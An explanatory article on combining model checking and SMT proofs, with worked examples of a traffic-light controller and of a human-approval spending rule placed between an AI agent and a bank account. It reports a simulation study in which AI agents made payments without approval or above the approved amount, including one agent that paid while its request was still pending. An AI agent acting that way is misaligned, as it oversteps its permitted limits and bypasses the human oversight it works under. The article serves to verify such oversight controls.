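# Combining model checking and SMT-based proof in verifying safety-critical systems

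## Background on model checking, SMT solving and what each guarantees

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design, a program or a set of rules has a stated property. Unlike a test suite, which exercises only some runs of a system, a proof covers every run that a model of the system allows. Engineers use formal verification mostly where a failure could kill people or cost a great deal of money, such as in aircraft, reactors, railway signalling and processors.

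Much of this work uses two automatic methods, model checking and SMT solving. A model checker takes a description of a system, usually a finite one, and searches every state the system can reach. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula that includes arithmetic and looks for values of the variables that make the formula true. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, started model checking in the early 1980s. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a handbook chapter by Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues (2009), traces the roots of SMT solving to about the same time, but modern solvers date from the late 1990s, when several groups began to build them on top of fast solvers for pure true-or-false logic.

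A safety-critical system usually moves through modes in some order and compares measured numbers with limits, so verifying it raises two kinds of question, the first suited to model checking and the second to SMT solving.

### Transition systems, safety and liveness

A transition system consists of a set of states, the states in which a run may start, and the steps allowed from each state to the next. Take a road junction with two traffic lights, one for north–south traffic (NS) and one for east–west traffic (EW). Each light is red, green or yellow, and the controller also remembers which light has the turn. At the start both lights are red and NS has the turn. Each step applies one of four rules:

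- The light that has the turn changes from red to green.
- A green light changes to yellow.
- A yellow light changes to red.
- While both lights are red, the turn may pass to the other light.

A state is then a triple giving the colour of the north–south light, the colour of the east–west light, and the holder of the turn, such as (green, red, NS). There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 such triples. A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed steps leads to it from a start state, and most of the 18 are unreachable.

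The important property here is that at least one light is always red. This is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens, and a finite run is enough to refute it, in this case one that leads to two non-red lights. Course notes from the University of Iowa pair safety with its opposite, reachability. A safety property fails exactly when some run reaches a bad state, so checking it means searching for reachable bad states. An invariant is a condition that is true in every reachable state.

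"The east–west light eventually turns green" is a different kind of claim, called a liveness property. Lecture slides from Shanghai Jiao Tong University summarize such properties as "Good things will eventually happen!" Only an endless run can refute one, because after any finite run the good thing may still happen. The junction has such an endless run, in which the north–south light cycles through green, yellow and red forever, because the fourth rule permits the turn to pass but doesn't require it. In a finite system an endless run must return to an earlier state, so the textbook method checks liveness properties by searching for cycles in a graph, as Barnat, Bloemen and colleagues explain in their chapter on parallel model checking.

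### Explicit-state search

The plainest kind of model checker visits the reachable states one by one and stores them. Holzmann, in a chapter on this explicit-state method, dates its basic algorithms to the late 1970s and early 1980s. For a safety property the procedure is short:

1. Put the start states into a queue and into a set of visited states.
2. Take the first state out of the queue and test the property in it. If the property fails there, stop and report the state.
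3. Otherwise work out every state that one step leads to. Ignore the ones already in the visited set. Add the others to that set and to the end of the queue, each with a pointer back to the state it came from.
4. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

On the junction it runs like this:

| State taken from the queue | States one step away | New ones, added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| (red, red, NS) | (green, red, NS), (red, red, EW) | both |
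| (green, red, NS) | (yellow, red, NS) | (yellow, red, NS) |
| (red, red, EW) | (red, green, EW), (red, red, NS) | (red, green, EW) |
| (yellow, red, NS) | (red, red, NS) | none |
| (red, green, EW) | (red, yellow, EW) | (red, yellow, EW) |
| (red, yellow, EW) | (red, red, EW) | none |

The queue is now empty, so the six states the search has visited are the only reachable ones. Each of them has a red light, which proves the property without checking the other twelve triples.

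Now suppose the designer wants to save a few seconds and lets the turn pass whenever neither light is green. The search then finds (yellow, green, EW), where cross traffic starts while cars are still clearing the junction. Following the pointers backwards gives the run: NS goes green, NS goes yellow, the turn passes, EW goes green. Such a run is called a counterexample. In *Counterexamples in Model Checking*, Debbi (2018) counts the ability to produce counterexamples among the major advantages of model checking over other formal methods, because they help the designer find the source of the error.

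Four steps is also the shortest possible run to a violation, because the first-in, first-out queue makes the search breadth-first. The checker processes all states at distance *n* from the start before any at distance *n* + 1. *Hoare Logic and Model Checking* (Mycroft, 2018) likewise describes the reachable set as a union of layers S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. The checker looks for the lowest layer that contains a violation and uses the stored pointers to recover the path in linear time. A depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before trying the next, would return a five-step run through the other light if it tried passing the turn first.

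However, Udupa, Desai and Rajamani (2016), in *Depth Bounded Explicit State Model Checking*, call the memory requirements of breadth-first search prohibitive for large state spaces, which is why explicit-state checkers use depth-first search there instead. Their algorithms limit the depth of a depth-first search but still find any violation that a run of at most *k* steps can show.

Breadth-first search can find a bug even in an infinite system. According to course notes from the University of Illinois, if each state has finitely many successors, then only finitely many states lie within any given number of steps, so the search covers them in finite time and eventually reaches any violation that exists. If there is no violation, the search may never finish, so it may be unable to confirm that an infinite system is safe.

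### How states multiply, and symbolic model checking

Every new variable multiplies the number of possible states by the number of values it can take. Adding a pedestrian button that is either pressed or not doubles the junction's 18 states to 36, and adding a timer that counts from 0 to 59 raises the total to 2,160. A district with twenty three-colour lights has 3²⁰ combinations of colours, about 3.5 billion, and a checker that examines a million states per second would need nearly an hour to cover them. At the same speed, the 2⁶⁴ combinations of two 32-bit integers would take about 585,000 years. The rules may keep the number of reachable states small, as they did above, but this is not guaranteed. Barnat and colleagues call this exponential growth a fundamental challenge to applying model checking. One common remedy is an abstraction, a smaller model that groups many concrete states into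 one.

Symbolic model checking addresses the same problem by using formulas to represent sets of states instead of listing them. A formula stands for all the states in which it is true, so "the north–south light is red" stands for six of the junction's 18 triples, and "*x* is less than *y*" covers a vast number of pairs of integers. Apalache, a symbolic checker for the specification language TLA+, takes input in the usual form. Its documentation, *Symbolic Model Checking*, treats a specification as three formulas: an initial-state predicate, a transition predicate and an invariant. The first symbolic checkers stored such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed graphs of yes-or-no questions. Depending on the system, a set of states may have a short description, or the diagram may grow as badly as the list would have.

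Bounded model checking, another symbolic technique, encodes *k* steps of the system as one formula, adds the condition that the property fails within those steps, and passes the result to a solver. *An Introduction to Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Rümmer, 2025) lists it among the typical applications of SMT. For the faulty junction, the formula for three steps has no solution but the formula for four steps has one, so a check that stopped at three steps would have missed the fault.

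### How an SMT solver proves a claim

An SMT solver searches for a solution that satisfies a set of assertions. To prove that a claim follows from some assumptions, one asserts the assumptions and the negation of the claim. If the solver returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable, no case exists in which the assumptions hold and the claim fails. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a beginner's tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), demonstrates this with the syllogism about Socrates. Given the assertions that all humans are mortal, that Socrates is human and that Socrates is not mortal, the solver returns "unsat".

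An SMT solver can prove that a claim holds for all values by showing that its negation has no solution. In SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for the solvers' common input language, a formula with free variables is satisfiable exactly when the same formula with "there exists" in front of each of those variables is satisfiable. If the negated claim is unsatisfiable, then no *x* makes the claim false, so the claim is true for every *x*. When *x* is a real number, the proof covers uncountably many values.

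In a small example, the junction's controller measures the queue of waiting cars, *q* metres, and sets the green time, *g* seconds. For queues up to 60 metres it gives 10 seconds plus half a second per metre, and for longer queues it gives 40 seconds. We want to prove that the green time lies between 10 and 40 seconds for every real *q* ≥ 0. To do this, we assert the rule, the range of *q* and the negated claim, *g* < 10 or *g* > 40.

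The solver first splits the problem in two. It gives each arithmetic statement a letter:

- *a*: *q* ≥ 0
- *b*: *q* ≤ 60
- *c*: *g* = 10 + *q*/2
- *d*: *g* = 40
- *e*: *g* < 10
- *f*: *g* > 40

This leaves a skeleton of four conditions, without numbers, that must all be true: *a*; not-*b* or *c*; *b* or *d*; *e* or *f*. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, a SAT solver, a program for pure true-or-false logic, works only on this skeleton, while a theory solver works only on sets of arithmetic statements and decides whether all the statements in a set can be true at once.

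The SAT solver's part is a search by trial. In the classic procedure, known as DPLL, it picks a truth value for one letter, works out what that forces, and goes back when it runs into a contradiction, as *A Tutorial on Satisfiability Modulo Theories* sets out. Here *a* is true from the outset. The search then goes as follows:

1. Try *b* true. The second condition forces *c*. Try *f* true. The theory solver now looks at *q* ≤ 60, *g* = 10 + *q*/2 and *g* > 40. The last two give *q* > 60, which contradicts the first. It returns the conflict, and the SAT solver adds a new condition: *b*, *c* and *f* are never all true.
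2. With *b* and *c* still true, *f* must now be false, so the fourth condition forces *e*. But *g* = 10 + *q*/2 and *g* < 10 give *q* < 0, against *a*. Second new condition: *a*, *c* and *e* are never all true.
3. With *b* true, neither *e* nor *f* is now possible, so *b* must be false. Then *d* is true, and *g* = 40. Trying *f* fails at once, since 40 is not greater than 40. Trying *e* fails too, since 40 is not less than 10.
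4. No choice is left. The answer is "unsat", and the claim holds for every real *q* ≥ 0.

If the designer had typed 70 instead of 60 in the rule, the statements in step 1 would be *q* ≤ 70, *g* = 10 + *q*/2 and *g* > 40. These have a common solution, so the solver would return "sat" with an example such as *q* = 70, *g* = 45.

Real solvers refine this exchange in two ways. They check the arithmetic before the SAT solver has settled every letter, which Barrett and colleagues, in the handbook chapter, call early pruning. They also use the theory solver to find consequences as well as conflicts, which the same chapter calls theory propagation: once *b* and *c* are true, the theory solver can deduce that *f* is false before the SAT solver tries a value for it. Barrett and colleagues note that some of the extra calls to the theory solver in early pruning are useless. For linear arithmetic over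 the reals, the theory solver is usually a version of the simplex algorithm that uses exact fractions, and Monniaux (2017), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, points out that the contradictory subset can be read off from the algorithm's table of equations.

The solvers compute with arbitrary precision, so their own rounding cannot invalidate a proof. But the proof is about real numbers, and the deployed controller probably uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference in their tutorial with SMT-LIB's separate theory of floating-point arithmetic, in which a solver quickly finds three numbers for which multiplying and then adding gives a different result from the processor's combined multiply-and-add operation. A proof over the reals applies to the controller only with an extra argument about rounding, or if someone redoes it in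 the floating-point theory, which takes more effort.

### What a solver can decide, and the answer "unknown"

A class of formulas is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right answer, "sat" or "unsat", for every formula in the class. Linear arithmetic over the reals, where variables may be added and multiplied by constants but not by each other, is decidable. A list of linear constraints that must all hold can be decided in polynomial time, according to the handbook chapter by Barrett and colleagues, which adds that simplex often does best in practice even though it is exponential in the worst case. Most of the difficulty comes from the "or"s in a formula, because each one may double the number of cases that the SAT solver has to try.

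Formulas are harder to solve when they multiply variables together. Polynomial formulas over the reals are still decidable, but the solving time can grow doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. A solver may therefore handle small problems but not finish somewhat larger ones in any practical time. Polynomial formulas over the integers are undecidable, so no program can settle all of them, however long it runs.

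No procedure can decide all formulas over the reals with sine either, because sine can be used to define the integers. Sine is zero exactly at the whole multiples of π, and π is the only number between 3 and 4 where sine is zero, so a formula about real numbers can use sine to state that a variable is a whole number. Every polynomial problem over the integers can then be written as a problem over the reals with sine, and a decision procedure for the second would solve the first. For the exponential function without sine, the question is open, but a procedure exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Solvers handle both functions with approximations and heuristics that succeed on some formulas and return no answer on others. This matters for verification because models of physical systems, such as a turning aircraft or a cooling pipe, often contain these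 functions.

A solver returns "unknown" when it cannot decide whether a formula is satisfiable. The documentation of cvc5, a widely used solver, lists the possible reasons under *UnknownExplanation*, including an incomplete theory solver, an unsupported feature, and a limit on time or memory. Formulas containing "for all" are another frequent cause. By default, cvc5 only tries to refute these, and it usually returns "unsat" or "unknown" quickly. Someone certifying a system has to treat "unknown" as "not proved". It is not evidence of a fault either, because it comes with no counterexample. The usual remedies are more time, a simpler formula or a narrower range of inputs.

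The two definite answers, "sat" and "unsat", are easier to trust because both can come with evidence. Anyone can check a "sat" answer by putting its values back into the formula. For "unsat", some solvers, such as cvc5, can produce a proof that a separate program can check. Without such a proof, the guarantee also depends on the solver having no bugs.

### The two guarantees as formulas

Write Reach(*M*) for the set of reachable states of a finite model *M*, and *P*(*s*) for "property *P* holds in state *s*". A completed model-checking run establishes the reachable-state guarantee:

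∀ *s* ∈ Reach(*M*): *P*(*s*)

Write *A*(*x*) for "the inputs *x* lie in the stated range and the system's rule applies to them", and *Q*(*x*) for the claim about them. An "unsat" for *A*(*x*) ∧ ¬*Q*(*x*) establishes the continuous-input guarantee:

∀ *x* ∈ ℝⁿ: *A*(*x*) → *Q*(*x*)

A state is in Reach(*M*) if some sequence of steps leads to it, so the first formula's guarantee covers every order of events that the model allows. It holds only for the finite model as written, with its fixed number of lights or agents. The second formula concerns a single evaluation of a rule, at any real input, and does not involve earlier steps. In the junction example, the search through six states does not check the green time at a queue of 59.7 metres, and the proof about green times would still be valid for a controller that turned both lights green together.

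### Inductive invariants

There is a way to get the first kind of guarantee with the second kind of tool. An inductive invariant is a condition *J* with two properties:

1. *J* is true in every start state.
2. If *J* is true in a state *s*, and a step leads from *s* to *s*′, then *J* is true in *s*′.

Together, the two conditions guarantee that *J* holds in every reachable state, meaning any state the system can reach from an initial state in a finite number of steps. The first condition establishes *J* in the initial states, and the second ensures that each step preserves it, however many steps there are. If *J* also implies the safety property *P*, then *P* holds in every reachable state.

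Neither condition depends on which states are reachable. The second covers every state that satisfies *J*, whether or not a run can reach it, so it is an ordinary formula about two states, *s* and *s*′. An SMT solver can negate this formula and look for a solution without keeping a queue or a set of visited states.

A true invariant may fail the test. At the junction, "at least one light is red" holds in every reachable state, but it is not inductive. The state (red, green, NS) satisfies the property, and although no run reaches that state, the first rule leads from it to (green, green, NS), where the property fails. A solver would return this kind of pair, which shows that the property is too weak to be proved by induction on its own, not that the controller has a bug.

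A stronger condition, that the light without the turn is red, is inductive and implies that at least one light is red. It is true at the start. If it holds before a light changes colour, the light without the turn is red and stays red, because only the light with the turn may leave red. When the turn passes, both lights are red, so the light that loses the turn is red. For the faulty controller, which passes the turn when neither light is green, the second check fails after a single step, from (yellow, red, NS) to (yellow, red, EW), where the light without the turn is yellow.

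The main work is finding the stronger condition. Some tools search for one automatically, and a variant called k-induction can use a weaker condition by assuming it in several successive states. In return, the proof does not depend on the size of the system. For example, a textbook chapter, *Protocol Validation*, proves by induction from the initial state that the acknowledgement numbers waiting in a communication channel are always in order, however many are waiting. Likewise, if the junction gets a clock that measures seconds as a real number and delays some of the steps, it has infinitely many states, and the table above could never list them all. The two conditions on *J* are still short formulas, and the same *J* still satisfies them, because a clock that only delays steps adds no new way for a light to change colour or for the turn to pass.

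## A worked example of a spending rule for an AI agent

The example in this section is constructed, and small enough to check by hand. An AI agent makes payments for a company, and the company puts an oversight rule between the agent and its bank account. An oversight rule runs outside the AI model and determines which of the agent's actions may proceed, which need a person's approval and which the system refuses. Each request has an amount *a*. A scorer, meaning a learned component that gives an action a number, rates the risk *r* of the request between 0 and 1. The rule has four clauses:

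1. If *r* < 0.5, pay at once.
2. If *r* > 0.5, wait until a person approves.
3. If neither clause 1 nor clause 2 applies, pay.
4. In every case, pay only if the total spent, including this payment, is at most 1,000.

Real payment systems have similar parts. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip the usual two-factor check for remote payments that pose a low risk. Providers must combine factors such as the payer's past spending and location into a risk score for each payment. The proofs below take the score as given, so if a fraudulent payment gets a score of 0.1, the rule allows it.

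### A gap between the sampled scores

The first two clauses both use strict inequalities, so a request with *r* = 0.5 matches neither. It falls through to clause 3, and the system pays it without asking anyone.

Suppose an engineer checks the rule with an explicit-state model checker. The checker can't try every real number, so the engineer lists six risk scores (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1). The checker tests whether any request with a risk of 0.5 or more can go out without approval. Under the rule, the agent pays at the first three scores and waits for approval at the other three, so the search finds no violation. That result is correct for the six scores, and running the checker for longer would not change it.

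An SMT solver can take every score at once. The query asks whether some score between 0 and 1 matches neither of the first two clauses:

```
(declare-const r Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 r) (<= r 1.0)))
(assert (not (< r 0.5)))
(assert (not (> r 0.5)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The third line means that *r* is at least 0.5, and the fourth means that it is at most 0.5. Only 0.5 satisfies both, so the solver returns "sat" with *r* = 1/2. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a guide to the solver Z3, explains that such constants stand for mathematical real numbers, not floating-point ones. The difference doesn't matter here because a computer stores 0.5 exactly, so the deployed rule has the same gap. If the scorer rounds to two decimals, there are 101 possible scores, and about one request in a hundred would fall into the gap if scores were spread evenly.

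The obvious repair is to write *r* ≥ 0.5 in clause 2. Rerunning the query with the new clause then returns "unsat". Another repair is to change clause 3 from "pay" to "wait", which leaves the gap but makes it harmless. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) describes both the check and this second repair for access to electronic prescriptions. One of its policies fails the solver's completeness check because it gives no decision for any action other than reading, while a version that denies by default passes.

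*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses an SMT solver in the same way, to rule out inputs for which a set of risk rules silently gives no decision. Its inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 3, so a search could in principle check every combination and reach the same result. But no list can include every real-valued score. A finer list of eleven scores, from 0 to 1 in tenths, would include 0.5 and find this gap, but would miss the same mistake at a threshold of 0.35. A model checker can avoid the problem if it works with regions, such as "below 0.5", "exactly 0.5" and "above 0.5", instead of sampled scores.

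Akarlar (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used sampled values to verify a real guard. The guard limits the prices and the advertising budget that an AI agent may set for a simulated online shop, and it corrects any proposal outside the limits. TLC, the explicit-state checker for TLA+, explored 52 weeks in which the agent could propose a price change of −50%, 0%, +20% or +60% and one of six advertising budgets. It checked about 174 million states, 7.6 million of them distinct, and found no violation. Akarlar calls this a mathematical proof, but it covers only the listed proposals, which do not include, for example, a 37% price increase. The price limits probably hold for every percentage, because the guard's last operation moves any price outside the limits back to the floor or the ceiling. This argument comes from reading the formula, and a short SMT query could confirm it without enumerating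 states.

Sampling is enough when someone can show that the worst case always falls on one of the samples. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a guard for AI agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. One of its conditions is that the total loss in a session, including the loss from the next transaction, may not exceed 5,000 dollars. The loss depends on prices known only to within half a percent, so the guard uses Z3 to check the policy over the whole range of prices. If the policy can fail, Z3 returns prices at which it fails and the loss they would cause. Ghosh concedes that this policy does not strictly need a solver, because its worst case lies at a corner of the range and a hand-written check of all the corners would be enough. The solver becomes necessary for policies with more complicated conditions, such as prices that move together. Checking the ends of the range is already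 not enough for the spending rule, because the engineer's list included both ends, 0 and 1, and the gap was in the middle.

### An approval that outlives its amount

With the gap closed, the system pays only if *r* < 0.5 or the request has an approval flag. An engineer can ask the solver to find a payment with *r* ≥ 0.5 and no flag. The solver returns "unsat" because those two conditions contradict the rule. No risky payment can therefore go out without the flag, whatever its amount or score.

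The query doesn't cover how the flag came to be set. A risky request goes through these steps:

- **Request.** The system is idle. The agent submits an amount, the system asks a person, and the status becomes pending.
- **Approve.** The person agrees, and the status changes from pending to approved. This status is the flag.
- **Amend.** The agent replaces the amount of a pending or approved request. The status stays the same.
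- **Pay.** If the status is approved and the budget allows it, the system pays the current amount and becomes idle again.
- **Cancel.** The person refuses or the agent withdraws the request, and the system becomes idle again.

To check these steps, the engineer gives a model checker two possible amounts, 10 and 90, and adds a variable that records the amount at the moment of approval. The rule itself never reads this variable. It is there only to express the property that the system never pays more than the person approved. Leaving the running total aside, the model has seven reachable states, and a breadth-first search finds this run:

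| Step | Status afterwards | Amount in the request | Amount approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 10 | pending | 10 | none |
| Approve | approved | 10 | 10 |
| Amend to 90 | approved | 90 | 10 |
| Pay 90 | idle | none | none |

Each step obeys the rule. The payment is wrong only because of what happened two steps earlier, which a query about a single payment leaves out.

AI agents have made this mistake in simulations. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four AI models on tasks in two simulated banks, where some transactions need a manager's approval for a particular amount. In one run, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had approval to transfer $43,650 and then found evidence for a transfer of $51,800. It submitted a new request, read that the request was still pending, and 85 seconds later transferred $51,800. The manager approved the larger amount about three minutes after the transfer.

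Rupawalla audited nine tasks. Agents carried out a transaction of this kind in 255 runs and broke the approval requirement in 41. Most of these failures were simpler than an amended amount. In 31 the agent had no approval at all, in five it paid more than the approved amount, and in five it paid 20.47 dollars less. An approval flag outside the model would have stopped the 31 and let the other ten through. The wording of the property also matters, because the five underpayments broke approvals for an exact amount, and a check for "never more than the person approved" would have missed them.

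The simplest repair is for Amend to send an approved request back to pending. The EU regulation places a similar requirement on payment providers. The code that authenticates a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. The model above doesn't include a payee, so searching it cannot reveal an agent that changes the payee after approval.

Checking the amount against a fixed limit just before payment is a weaker safeguard. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an insurance claim. A person approves 4,800 dollars under a rule with a limit of 5,000, and the estimate later rises to 7,200. A limit check would catch that increase but not a rise to 4,950. An approval that records the conditions under which the person gave it would catch both.

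After the repair to Amend, the model has five reachable states, and the search finds no violation for the amounts 10 and 90. To cover other amounts, one can prove that if the status is approved, the amount in the request equals the amount approved. Approve makes the two equal, and no step changes the amount while leaving the status approved, so this condition is inductive and holds for every real amount.

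### A proof of the budget for all amounts

Write *s* for the total spent so far. The claim is that *s* ≤ 1,000 in every reachable state. Clause 4 provides the guard: the system pays only if *s* + *a* ≤ 1,000. The proof is by induction:

1. At the start *s* = 0, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose that *s* ≤ 1,000 and the system takes a step. If the step is a payment, the new total is *s*′ = *s* + *a*, and the guard gives *s*′ ≤ 1,000. If it is any other step, *s*′ = *s*, which is at most 1,000 by assumption.

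For the payment step, the solver receives *s* ≤ 1,000, *s* + *a* ≤ 1,000, *s*′ = *s* + *a* and the negated claim *s*′ > 1,000. The second and third constraints imply *s*′ ≤ 1,000, which contradicts the negated claim, so the solver returns "unsat". The argument does not depend on the number of payments or their amounts.

A search can pass here without testing the guard. Suppose the engineer limits it to four payments, each of 10 or 90. The total can then never exceed 360, so the search would pass even if somebody had deleted the guard. It takes at least twelve such payments to exceed 1,000. These fixed limits, called the scope bound of the search, exclude every run in which the guard matters. With the guard in place, the engineer can drop the limit on the number of payments and the search will end, because the total can take only 101 values, the multiples of 10 from 0 to 1,000. The search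 still covers only payments of 10 and 90.

The proof also has a limitation, because it allows *a* to be negative. An agent that requests a payment of −500 lowers the total to −500 and can then pay out 1,500 before reaching the limit. The claim *s* ≤ 1,000 holds throughout, but the company has lost 1,500 unless the negative payment brought in money. The rule needs the condition *a* > 0.

If the guard were *s* ≤ 1,000, without the new amount, the second step of the proof would fail, and the solver would return a case such as *s* = 1,000 and *a* = 90. One test in the EU regulation has a guard of this kind. It lets a payment of up to 30 euros skip authentication if the previous payments since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros. Read literally, this allows payments totalling up to 130 euros without authentication.

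The proof also assumes that checking the guard and making the payment are a single step. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows what can happen when they are separate. A coordinator is allowed two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. Both workers send their payments, but the reply to A gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and refunds its share. B spends the refund, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have now made three payments when only two were allowed, although each of the coordinator's calculations looked correct at the time.

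In the spending rule, Pay would become two steps, one that reserves the amount and one that settles it. If *h* is the total reserved, the invariant becomes *s* + *h* ≤ 1,000, and it fails if a timeout reduces *h* while the payment can still go through. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore keeps an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is authenticated evidence of what happened, or writes the amount off permanently. They prove the protocol safe under stated assumptions, including that every payment passes through a trusted gateway. They also check it with a bounded TLA+ search, which covers only the scope they declare.

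A proof about the rule does not by itself verify the program that implements it, as *Token Budgets* acknowledges.

*Token Budgets* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof and a TLC search of the same model of an agent's budget. It describes both as consistency checks on the specification, not as a proof about the compiled program.

### A false alarm and how to remove it

Another property worth proving is that the system never treats a request as approved unless it has asked a person. To state this, we add a variable *asked*. Request sets it to yes, Pay and Cancel set it back to no, and Amend leaves it unchanged. The property is then "if the status is approved, *asked* is yes".

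This is true in every reachable state, because request is the only way to leave idle, and it sets *asked* to yes and the status to pending at the same time. But when an engineer gives the solver the induction step, the solver returns a violation. It starts in a state where the status is pending and *asked* is no. The person then approves, which changes the status to approved while *asked* is still no.

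As with the junction's state (red, green, NS), this is not a bug, because no run reaches the state "pending, nobody asked". That state satisfies the property, which only restricts approved requests. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a state a counterexample to induction, meaning one that satisfies the property but can lead in one step to a state that doesn't. It also shows that if the property is an invariant, every counterexample to induction is unreachable. If a run could reach one, one more step would take it to a state that violates the property.

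The solver's answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the alarm is real, but in this example a model checker can show it immediately. The three statuses and two values of *asked* make six combinations, and the model checker's search reaches only three: idle with *asked* at no, pending with *asked* at yes, and approved with *asked* at yes.

The list of reachable states also suggests the repair, which is to add the condition "if the status is pending, *asked* is yes". Adding a condition to make a property inductive is called strengthening. The new condition holds at the start, Request establishes it, and no step sets *asked* to no while the status is pending. Approve can now start only from a state in which *asked* is yes, so it preserves the original property too. The solver returns "unsat" for both conditions together, which completes the proof.

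Using k-induction, which assumes the original property for several successive states, would not have helped. The agent may amend a pending request any number of times, so the solver can always insert enough amendments before the approval while remaining in the unreachable state.

Sometimes no single condition works. Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.ProofTools.Strengthen*, takes a loop that starts with *x* = *y* = 1 and repeatedly replaces both numbers by their sum. The claim *y* ≥ 1 fails the induction step when *x* = −1 and *y* = 1, and the claim *x* ≥ 0 fails it when *x* = 0 and *y* = −1. The two claims pass together because each rules out the other's counterexample.

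Extra conditions are hard to find for larger systems, so Su and colleagues use a language model to propose them. Their tool first runs a bounded search for a reachable state that violates the proposal, which filters out many false ones with little computation. It then checks whether the proposal removes the counterexample and whether the whole set is now inductive. A bad proposal can waste time but cannot produce a false proof, because the tool accepts a result only when the final induction check succeeds.

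This false alarm is still useful to a designer because it shows that Approve never checks *asked* and relies on Request to have set it. If a programmer later adds another way to create pending requests, such as importing them from an old system, the unreachable state may become reachable. Having Approve check *asked* itself would prevent this and also make the original property inductive without strengthening.

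### Finding the amended payment with a solver

An SMT solver can also find the payment of 90 on an approval of 10. The earlier query missed it because it contained only the score and the flag. OCamlPro's *Unrolling and BMC* describes bounded model checking, which can find this payment. The engineer encodes the status, the amount and the approved amount before and after each step, then asks the solver for a run that starts idle and ends by paying more than the person approved. The solver returns "unsat" for three steps and "sat" for four. It can assign any real numbers to the two amounts, so this query covers more amounts than the search did.

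An induction check finds the fault in a single step. The condition "the amount of an approved request is at most the amount approved" fails when the agent amends an approved request from 10 to 90. This time the state before the step is reachable, so the fault is real. Conversely, the model checker finds the gap at *r* = 0.5 once someone adds 0.5 to its list of scores.

The two guarantees therefore differ because of the questions posed as well as the tools used. A query about one payment cannot find a fault in the order of events, and a search over six scores will miss a fault that occurs only at a seventh. The choice of tool still affects how hard it is to widen the question. The solver covers all real amounts with one variable, but the four-step query covers only four steps. Proving the rule for any number of steps requires an inductive invariant, which somebody has to find.

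## One search with listed modes and symbolic numbers

Checking the spending rule required a search for the order of events and separate solver queries for the numbers. Several methods handle both in one search. They list a system's modes, such as idle, pending and approved, and describe a whole set of numbers for each mode. The kind of set they can describe determines whether they cover real numbers and whether the search is sure to end.

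### Timed automata

An early method of this kind works on timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced around 1990. A timed automaton has a finite set of modes and some real-valued clocks, which all run at the same speed. A step may require a clock to be above or below a whole number, and it may reset clocks to zero.

For example, suppose the spending rule gets two deadlines. A person must approve a request within 20 minutes, and the system must pay within 10 minutes of the approval. Clock *y* starts at the request and clock *x* at the approval. Since both are real numbers, there are infinitely many combinations, but many of them behave alike. Alur and Dill put two combinations into the same region if they agree on three points:

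- the whole part of each clock
- which clocks show exactly a whole number
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts

The fractional parts matter because they determine which clock reaches its next whole number first. At *x* = 2.3 and *y* = 5.8, *y* reaches 6 before *x* reaches 3, while at *x* = 2.8 and *y* = 5.3, *x* reaches 3 first. From any two combinations of clock values in the same region, the same steps are possible now and after waiting. Once a clock exceeds the largest number that the automaton compares it with, its exact value no longer matters, so the number of regions is finite and a model checker can search them all.

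There are usually too many regions to list, so Uppaal, a tool that the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg have developed since the 1990s, works with larger sets called zones. Limits on the clocks and on the differences between them define each zone. Right after an approval, the zone is *x* = 0 and 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 20. Both clocks then advance at the same rate, so *y* − *x* stays between 0 and 20. The payment step adds *x* ≤ 10, so *y* ≤ 30 and every payment happens within 30 minutes of the request. Uppaal needs no SMT solver for this, because it can represent a zone as a table of limits.

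Zones alone don't guarantee that the search ends. If a loop resets one clock every minute and never resets another, the difference between them grows by a minute each time round, producing a new zone. Uppaal therefore drops exact limits that are larger than any number in the model.

This depends on clocks being very simple variables. If the model can pause and resume them, no procedure can decide for every model whether it reaches a bad state. Amounts of money and risk scores, which can jump to any value, need a different method.

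### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction groups states by their answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, called predicates. For the risk score in the spending rule, the natural predicates are the conditions of the first two clauses, *r* < 0.5 and *r* > 0.5. Two predicates give four combinations, and a solver checks which of them are possible for a score between 0 and 1:

| *r* < 0.5 | *r* > 0.5 | Solver's answer | Scores in the group |
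|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | unsat | none |
| yes | no | sat | 0 up to, but not including, 0.5 |
| no | yes | sat | above 0.5, up to 1 |
| no | no | sat | exactly 0.5 |

The solver discards the top row. The other three groups cover every real score, because each score gives some answer to both questions.

The tool then builds an abstract model whose states combine a mode with one of these groups. It adds a step from abstract state *A* to abstract state *B* if the solver finds a concrete state in *A* with a real step into *B*. A model checker can search the result like any other finite model. For the original rule, it finds the unapproved payment at *r* = 0.5, which checking only the six sampled scores missed.

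To see why a proof about the abstract model carries over to the real system, write α(*s*) for the abstract state that contains the concrete state *s*, and call an abstract state bad if it contains any bad concrete state. The construction guarantees two things:

1. If *s* is a start state, then α(*s*) is an abstract start state.
2. If a step leads from *s* to *s*′, then an abstract step leads from α(*s*) to α(*s*′).

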